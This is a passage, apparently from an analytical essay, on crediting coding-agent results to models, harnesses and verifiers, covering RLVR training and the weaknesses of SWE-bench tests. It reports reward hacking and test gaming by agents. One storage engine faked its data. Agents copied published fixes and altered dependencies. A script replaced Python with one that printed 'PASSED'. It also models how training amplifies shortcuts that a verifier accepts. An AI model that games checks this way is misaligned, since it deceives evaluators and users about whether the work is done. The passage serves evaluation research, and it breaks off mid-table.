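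The 40-fold difference in tokens is probably exaggerated. Goose's figure averages about 750 tokens per turn, which is less than the instructions alone take up in mini-SWE-agent, the leanest harness Liu and Han measured. Harnesses report token use differently, and Goose's total may not count the history it resends each turn.

Liu and Han's cost figures are a better guide because they apply one price list to each model and count repeated input. With some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Each task solved with that model cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Over two runs of the hard tasks, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 and OpenCode 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A buyer could reasonably choose between these harnesses on price, after checking that the chosen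 model has no particular trouble with the cheaper one.

### Why the model's share can also be 2.7%

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The model accounted for 2.7% of the variance and the harness for 0.3%. These shares seem impossible to reconcile with Bulut's.

The results differ mostly because the studies split different kinds of variation. Bulut split the variation in ability between agents, while Dan and colleagues split the variation in whether individual attempts succeeded. The choice of task accounted for 32% of that variation, and another 65% was variation between attempts that task, model and harness didn't explain. On this measure, even large differences between agents produce small percentages. If one agent solves 60% of the tasks and another solves 40%, the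 choice of agent explains only 4% of the variance in outcomes.

The two results look much more alike without the variation that comes from the tasks or is unexplained. The model, the harness and their pairing together account for 3.3% of the variance in outcomes. Of that 3.3%, the model accounts for about 80%, the harness 9% and the pairing 11%. Bulut's figures are similar, at 81%, 14% and 5%, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two studies measure variance on different scales.

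It also depends heavily on one model. Each figure below is the percentage of the 642 tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Inkling scores well below the other two models, and it is the only one whose score changes much between harnesses. Without it, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are 0.9 points apart on average and the harnesses span about 0.8 points, so the choice of model matters barely more than the choice of harness. All the scores are also close to 100%, which leaves little room for a better harness to help either model. A claim that the model earns 80% of the score, or 3%, means very little unless the reader knows which models, harnesses and tasks were compared.

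### An experiment that would isolate the verifier

These studies are better evidence about harnesses than about verifiers. Every harness in the main comparisons by Liu and Han and by Dan and colleagues let the agent run code, and therefore tests, so switching harnesses did not remove that verifier. GLM-5.3 spent between 30% and 58% of its working time testing, building and checking code, depending on the harness. Even if running tests doubled every agent's score, these comparisons could still find small harness effects, because every harness would provide the same benefit. Any difference in how well models use test results would count as a model effect.

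Dan and colleagues found that the odds of success roughly doubled when an agent ran tests after its last edit, even after controlling for the harness, programming language and length of the run. But agents may test more when a repair is going well, which could also explain the similar finding by Kapoor and colleagues. Measuring how much the tests contributed requires removing them and comparing the success rates.

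A crossed experiment could do this. It might use four models, from weak to strong, in three harnesses, with and without a verifier. In the condition without one, the agent would keep its tools for searching, reading and editing files but couldn't run any code. Removing the whole command line from a harness such as mini-SWE-agent would also remove the agent's only way to read the project, and its score would collapse for reasons unrelated to testing. (Running code also helps an agent explore how a program behaves, so a third condition that allows this but hides the project's own tests would be useful if money permits.)

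Each of the 24 combinations would attempt the same 500 tasks five times, for a total of 60,000 attempts, as many as Bjarnason and colleagues ran. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of one run through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so 120 runs would cost about $42,000 to $60,000. The tasks should probably be harder, and so more expensive, because Claude Opus 5.5 already solves about 94% of the easier ones and has little room to improve.

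Bulut's equation would then need a verifier effect and terms for how that effect varies with the model and the harness. If the verifier helped every model a great deal, more of the credit would belong to the system than these studies suggest. If its benefit shrank steadily as models improved, the case for crediting the model would be much stronger. If the benefit grew with the model's ability, as the planning results with o1 hinted, dividing the credit into separate shares would make less sense. The reruns would show which of these differences are larger than chance would explain. The model would still get credit for whatever it had learned from verifiers in training.

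## The view that verifiers shaped the model during training

Switching off a verifier during a run doesn't show what it contributed in training, because that contribution is already in the model's weights. In a customer service example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletarì, 2026), a traveller asks an agent to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only after a manager approves. The model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. The researchers then trained it for 50 steps on other tasks, using a program that inspected the records the agent left behind and rewarded the model when they were correct. The trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

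Of 507 test tasks, the number that the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. It was still far from reliable, failing at least once on the other 400. The program gave the agent no help during those attempts, so removing it then would not have changed the results.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gain in coding in *EXECCRITIC*. They trained a small Qwen model with rewards based on how its patches performed in tests. Training raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by the model's first patches from 61.2% to 68.3%. Running a separately written test on each patch, and letting the agent revise any patch that failed, added another 4.3 percentage points. Here verifiers seem to have improved results more in training than during the run. The comparison is rough because the agent could probably run its own checks in both conditions, and a second trained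 model wrote the separate test.

### From a verdict to a change in the weights

The most common way to do RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight worked answers to 17 × 24, and two of them end in 408, the correct answer. The verifier compares only the final answers with the key, and gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

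The training program then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group. This is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all eight rewards. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct answers slightly more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers slightly less likely. It then samples new answers from the changed model and repeats the process, usually with many problems at once.

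A limit called clipping stops any single update from going too far. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the program tries to increase the smaller of these two quantities:

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer by more than 20% in one update doesn't increase the training objective any further.

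The formula strongly reinforces rare successes. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason why ordinary RLVR tends to be limited to problems the model could already solve.

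### New solutions or likelier ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for that ceiling by drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem and counting a problem as solvable if any answer was right. They compared base models (models before RLVR) with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on the first try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries.

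In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested on 821 others. The results are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
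| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps raised pass@1 on unseen problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4.

A model can also guess the final answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so luck doesn't explain most of the base model's successes there. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer are right, and concludes that the training encourages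 correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Even if they are right, the verifier contributed a great deal. A base model that can solve 69% of the problems in 256 tries is useful only with a perfect verifier to pick out the right answers. After training, the model gets 28% right on a single try with no verifier. It has learned to do part of the verifier's job of selecting right answers, but only part, since its single-try score is still 41 points below what the base model could reach in 256 tries.

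A model can improve on average while becoming less likely to solve some problems. Suppose algebra solves 80% of a set of problems, drawing a diagram solves the other 20%, and neither method works on the other's problems. A model that uses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and in ten tries it solves 99.9%. Training favours algebra because algebra earns rewards more often. Once the model uses algebra 99% of the time, its pass@1 rises to 79%, but in ten tries it solves only 82%.

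*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) proves a general version. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes the model less likely to solve at least one problem. But if one strategy is best on every problem, the model can improve without becoming less likely to solve any of them. The proof treats training as moving probability among strategies the model already has, so it can't rule out that real training sometimes creates new ones.

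Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that training with verifiers can teach a model to solve new problems. They followed the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total fell and hid the gains. They argue that this happens because most of the training goes to problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it would almost certainly solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can't increase the number of problems it can solve and may narrow its range of methods.

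When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A model would learn nothing from such problems under the group-relative formula, so they used a rule that makes the sampled wrong answers less likely. Even so, it's hard to tell a new solution from a very rare one. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

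Coverage doesn't always fall, either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B at stages of its RLVR training. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but this was measured on 128 problems, so the gain is only three problems. A plausible rule from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is that training helps if the base model's most common answer is right, and harms if the right answer is present but less common.

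On balance, these studies suggest that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely and occasionally adds new ones. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because most involved models with around 7 billion parameters, trained for a short time on a narrow set of problems.

### Learning to recover from mistakes

All of those experiments scored single answers. Yue and colleagues suggested that many rounds of interaction with an environment might teach models something new, and two later studies give this some support.

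Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions to use a search tool. They gave the base and trained models 64 tries at each of 300 test problems. The trained model solved 251 and the base model 243. The whole difference came from two groups of search questions. In each group, the trained model solved five problems that the base model didn't and missed one that the base model solved. The margin is small, but on questions where each search depended on the result of the last, the trained model's lead grew with more tries, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics.

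Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, also found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of tries grew, and looked for the reason. They put Qwen3-4B, before and after training, into the same half-finished tasks and compared the next steps. On a coding task where unit tests could score each step, the trained model did better than the base model only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% after the researchers inserted an error. From those errors, the trained model went on to complete 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The trained model lost much of its advantage when the researchers allowed only a few turns.

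Training with verifiers makes it harder to divide credit for reliability between the model and external verifiers. The model learned to recover from mistakes because a verifier rewarded the runs in which it did, but it can use that skill only if it gets feedback and has time to act on it. If a harness stops running tests, the agent loses both the test results and much of the benefit of having learned to use them. Switching tests off during a run would therefore measure the verifier's effects in training and at run time together.

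### Gains from random rewards

Comparing a model before and after RLVR can badly overstate how much the model learned from the verifier. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards, some deliberately useless. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
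|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain. But on two versions of OLMo2-7B, scores stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and rose substantially only with correct ones. Llama models also gained little or got worse.

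Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. But even if every answer had used code, with accuracy still at 60.9%, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved as well.

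Random rewards should push each token's probability up about as often as down. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of these rewards to clipping, which can favour behaviour that is already common. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 10% has limits at 8% and 12%. A token at 90% has a lower limit of 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising. Over many updates, common habits tend to become more common. Qwen's mathematics models happened to have a useful habit that this process could strengthen.

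The model may also have remembered some of the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to benchmark problems that were already in the models' training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces spurious gains to memorised shortcuts inside the model. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memory may not explain all of the gains, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how spurious rewards can help even without contaminated data.

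Some gains from training may come from the model presenting its answers better. When Chen and colleagues counted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since these are easy to add.

Measuring how much a verifier improved a model during training therefore requires comparing the model with a copy trained for just as long on random rewards. By this comparison, 7.7 points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 29.1-point gain on MATH-500 come from the information in the correct answers. For the OLMo models, most of the gain would come from that information. A single figure for the verifier's contribution in training would be wrong for at least one of these families.

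### What carries over to work without a verifier

Models can get almost unlimited, automatically scored practice in mathematics and programming. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that models improve faster at checkable tasks for this reason, and that they may level off at a lower standard on the rest. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from the same month, says that every capability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve".

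Anthropic's evidence is substantial, but much of it comes from work that is at least partly checkable. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate, as judged by a Claude model, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. Nobody had told Claude how to proceed, but it is easy to check whether the jobs still crash, so in that respect the task is closer to the Django bug than to a company's strategy for entering a new market.

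The most relevant evidence concerns research judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The newer model therefore did better at something no simple program can score. But the judge came from the same family as the models it was judging, and Anthropic had selected moments when the human choice was poor. Anthropic also says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

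Skills that are easy to measure are often easy to train, so a claim about every capability that a company can measure may not apply to skills that are hard to measure. Ord and Anthropic could both be right for now, since two kinds of skill can improve together for years before one levels off.

Controlled experiments show that gains from training carry over well to similar tasks, at least early on. When Yue and colleagues trained a model on Omni-MATH, the first 150 steps added about 16 points on the training problems, 15 on unseen problems from the same collection and 40 on MATH-500. The next 300 steps added 16, 3 and 2 points, respectively. By then, the model was apparently learning mostly about the specific problems it was training on.

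Transfer to a different kind of task looks weaker. Zhai and colleagues left mathematics out of their search training, and the model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after. They used only 200 training questions, so this result is weak evidence about training at the scale of a leading laboratory. All of these experiments also used test problems with answer keys. A proper test of Ord's argument would train one copy of a model on checkable tasks with correct rewards and another with random ones, then have experts grade both copies' market strategies without knowing which copy produced each.

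Developers can also try to make such work checkable by writing a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. For a market strategy, the rubric might give three points for comparing rivals' prices, two for estimating the cost of entry and one for saying when the company should withdraw. A model judge marks each item. A strategy that satisfies the first two earns five of the six points, or a reward of 0.83. The rest of the training works as before.

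With a rubric, the judge answers several narrow questions instead of one vague one, which may make its marks more consistent. But a strategy could compare incorrect prices, or satisfy all three items and still be a bad idea. A higher rubric score after training shows that the model has become better at satisfying the rubric. Finding out whether its strategies have improved requires graders who don't rely on the same list.

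Another option is to train models on examples of good work, as *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes for tasks that have no verifier. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat the base model however many tries the two were given. If this also worked for tasks such as strategy, it would narrow the gap that Ord expects. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned from verifiers, so the model trained on its mathematics solutions benefited from them indirectly. For strategy, someone would first have to supply good examples.

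### Learning the verifier's mistakes

Training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a correct answer and a wrong one from the same group, both get the same advantage, and the model becomes more likely to produce both. Wrong answers of that kind can then come to outnumber correct ones if they earn rewards more often.

Liu models training as multiplying the share of attempts that use each strategy by e^(τf), where f is how often the strategy earns a reward and τ is the amount of training, and then rescaling the shares to add up to one. Suppose honest work passes the verifier 40% of the time and is always correct when it passes, while a shortcut passes 90% of the time and is never correct. The model initially takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts, and training continues until τ is 10.

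| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use the shortcut | 1% | 60% |
| Attempts that the verifier accepts | 41% | 70% |
| Attempts that are correct | 40% | 16% |
| Verifier's false-pass rate | 1.5% | 64% |

The reported score rises by nearly 30 points while the true success rate falls by more than half. Anyone who tested the verifier on the original model's work would have found a false-pass rate of 1.5% and probably trusted it. The verifier hasn't changed, but the model now produces far more of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A false-pass rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date afterwards.

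False fails are usually less dangerous than false passes, because they withhold a reward from good work without giving the model anything bad to imitate. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that wrongly passing bad work reduced the final score more than wrongly failing good work did, in experiments where models that interpret images supplied the rewards.

A model trained with verifiers may therefore improve partly by learning to pass graders' checks. When a similar verifier also grades the benchmark, the published score doesn't separate that skill from the ability to do the work.

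Researchers could test whether training strengthens a model's tendency to follow its grader over its users by comparing versions from different stages of the same training run. They could teach each version that its grader rewards one behavior and its users want another, then observe which behavior it chooses. If later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often, differences in design or earlier training couldn't explain the trend.

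## Whether passing the tests means the job is done

A coding agent made a key-value store about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but its version no longer stored any data. A key-value store is a simple database in which a program saves a value under a name and later uses that name to retrieve it. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports that the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica described the case at a conference. The values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's code calculated each value on request instead of storing it.

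*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, traces the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the store must keep the values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious. The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and the real ones ("model" here means the assumed conditions, not a language model). Real users store values that no program could predict. Testing with unpredictable values would have caught this trick without any change to the written requirements. But the agent might then have kept everything in memory and lost it whenever the machine restarted, and a requirement to "put and get values" doesn't rule that out either.

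Tests can also fail to enforce written requirements, a problem Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap. In SWE-bench, the bug report serves as the requirements, and the hidden tests check only part of it. A patch that passes may therefore mishandle an untested case. It may also do everything in the bug report and still be unfit to add to the project.

### What maintainers would accept

The most direct evidence on that second problem comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 tasks. They decided whether they would merge each patch and, if not, gave the main reason. METR counted patches that failed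 the hidden tests as rejections.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They knew that some patches came from humans but not which ones, and they accepted only 68% of these 47. Human review is evidently an imperfect verifier too, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. An agent whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

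After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below their test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Together, these gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks, while reviewers would have merged about 23% of their patches, or 33% after adjustment. So about two in five passing patches would have been rejected even after allowing for strict reviewers. The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

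The maintainers gave three kinds of reason: the patch didn't do what the issue asked, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only the first two mean that broken code passed the tests. A patch that repeats an existing function or ignores the project's conventions may work, but the maintainers would have to keep working with it for years.

METR also found that test scores rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year. This is much weaker evidence, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 20. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the difference was reversed. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about the same data, questions which trend line best describes the acceptance rates. With only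 five models, several lines would fit about equally well.

The choice of verifier has a larger effect on estimates of the length of task an agent can handle. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model would succeed half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when the tests determined success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR is confident that the tests give much longer estimates, but the exact figures depend on extrapolation because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

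METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what these models can do. Each agent submitted its patch with no chance to revise it, whereas a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have helped. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap describes agents more than a year old.

An earlier, smaller study shows more clearly what a patch can lack even when it passes the tests. In METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source libraries and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, one had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing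 documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time that the original developers had spent on these tasks. The agent had therefore done most of the work. The test score gave it full credit, while the review gave it none. (Four patches are very few, and METR's own staff made the estimates rather than the libraries' maintainers.)

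### Newer models and stricter standards

More recent benchmarks hold newer models to a stricter standard than passing tests. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on Senior SWE-Bench. Each produced what Snorkel calls a "tasteful solve" on 33 tasks, or 34.7%, but only 13 of those tasks were common to all three. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-benchVerified. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the 62-point difference can't be attributed entirely to the stricter standard.

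For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what would make a patch acceptable in their own projects, which took about 40 hours per task. Each patch earns points from a weighted checklist but gets zero if it fails any essential item, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that FrontierCode's false-pass rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's and that the strongest models still struggle. Neither benchmark shows how METR's maintainers would judge current models' patches, so it's unclear whether the 24-point gap has narrowed.

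Some of what reviewers want can be turned into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) takes extra requirements that reviewers raised about real patches, such as compatibility with existing code, and checks them with separate tests. A patch can pass the tests of the requested behaviour and still fail these additional ones. To the extent that this works, part of METR's gap comes from missing tests rather than from qualities that no test could check.

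### Stronger tests

Writing more tests can also expose patches that plainly don't work. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on both the human fix and the agents' passing patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were at fault. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data in x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had missing values, so a patch from IBM's agent passed even though it gave an error when only x had missing values.

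The new tests showed that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests. Of the agents' 584 passing patches on those tasks, 92 were wrong. The program that reads the test logs also had faults. When a log entry ran over two lines, the program could read a comment as the test's name. Correcting the tests and the log reader turned 169 passes on SWE-bench Verified into failures and left the top two agents tied.

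Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went much further. They used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the repair affects but the original tests never run. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject any that still passed. The table shows the results of applying the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the agents stayed the same.

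| Added tests | Tasks affected, of 500 | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score, in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 doubtful tasks | 206 | 1,683 | 11.2 | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 251 | 2,184 | 14.6 | 0.82 |

The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The new leader's score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. The tests for harder tasks were no better. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents' scores were much lower to begin with, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

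In the 53 doubtful tasks, the new tests at first required details of the human fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues repaired those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. A reader who doesn't trust the repairs can use the middle row, which still shows that at least 15% of the passing patches were wrong. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

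Whether a patch is wrong isn't always obvious, though. In one task, the agent had to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The human fix converts the password to text first, because the new method accepts only text. The original test tried only text passwords, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. Those patches would crash on a password stored as a number, which is a real fault. But the request, as *SWE-ABS* presents it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a critic could say the stronger test enforces a requirement the agents never saw.

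### Tests that reject correct work

Tests that are too weak raise scores, and tests that are too strict lower them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found both kinds and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher put the figure at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%. Frontier models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

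Overly strict tests matter most among the tasks that good agents still fail. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark). One flawed task came from a change that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The task describes only one bug, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed only that one and failed.

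Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. Memory apparently helped it meet a requirement that a capable newcomer couldn't have known about.

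Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many points strict tests take off scores. They gave two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both judges thought a reasonable, correct fix could fail. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In one Django task, for instance, a date field crashed when someone entered an enormous year. To pass the test, the repaired code must return exactly "0-0-0", a value that isn't in the bug report.

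Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and reran them on 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% of which now passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to the score of each of the top 30 agents, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, and change the rank of 28 of them. These score increases are upper bounds because looser tests can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, and most of the ones they inspected missed a case related to the bug.

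*SWE-ABS* also examined the top 30 entries on this leaderboard, so the two results are roughly comparable. Stronger tests lowered scores by about 15 points on average, while looser tests raised the typical agent's score by at most about 9. Both corrections have weaknesses, but using only the stronger tests would probably underrate the agents, and using only the looser ones would certainly overrate them.

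METR looked for false fails too and found them in only one of 27 issues, but it hadn't picked the failed patches at random. Dan and colleagues found far more faults when they reviewed SWE-Bench Pro task by task, and they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They classified 403 of the 480 as having defects that can make a correct solution fail, such as an unstated requirement or a faulty grading setup, and another 56 as having defects that make the task too easy. In one of those 56, a storage function that never stored anything could pass, much like Stoica's database.

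The 403 tasks aren't a count of wrongly failed patches, because many of the repairs only narrowed which tests the grader ran. Still, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. A ceiling of around 80% on the old version would have been easy to read as a limit on what models could do, when much of it may have come from the tests. (Newer models also account for some of the rise, and nobody has separated the two effects.)

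### Passing with the published fix

An agent with web access can pass the tests by looking up the answer, since SWE-bench tasks come from public projects and the human fix is usually on GitHub. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The agents chose when to search, so the 25-point difference may not come entirely from having the answer. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked network access to everything except the model.

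Dan and colleagues provide a better estimate of how much copying raises a model's score. They found that one frontier model had copied the human solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The model could apparently have solved about two-thirds of these tasks without copying, but the other 114 are 16% of the benchmark.

Blocking the network didn't stop every shortcut. The original grader ran in the same workspace as the agent, and Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". Some agents that could no longer download a fix altered stored copies of other software the project uses, and those changes wouldn't appear in their patches. Dan and colleagues now copy each patch into a fresh workspace and run the tests there.

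Faking a result in this way is a false pass, but copying the published fix isn't, because the patch is correct and any fair test should accept it. Better tests can't detect copying, so evaluators have to block the agent's access to the fix or read the record of what the agent did.

### Correcting a score for the verifier's errors

If the verifier's error rates are known, anyone can work back from a reported score to the true one. Rearranging the earlier equation for a reported score gives:

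true success = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose an agent scores 70% and the tests reject 5% of correct patches. If they also accept 20% of wrong patches, true success is (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or about 67%. If they accept 40%, it is 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. The table gives other cases for a reported score of 70%.

| False-pass rate | True success with 5% false fails | True success with 15% false fails |
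|---|---|---|
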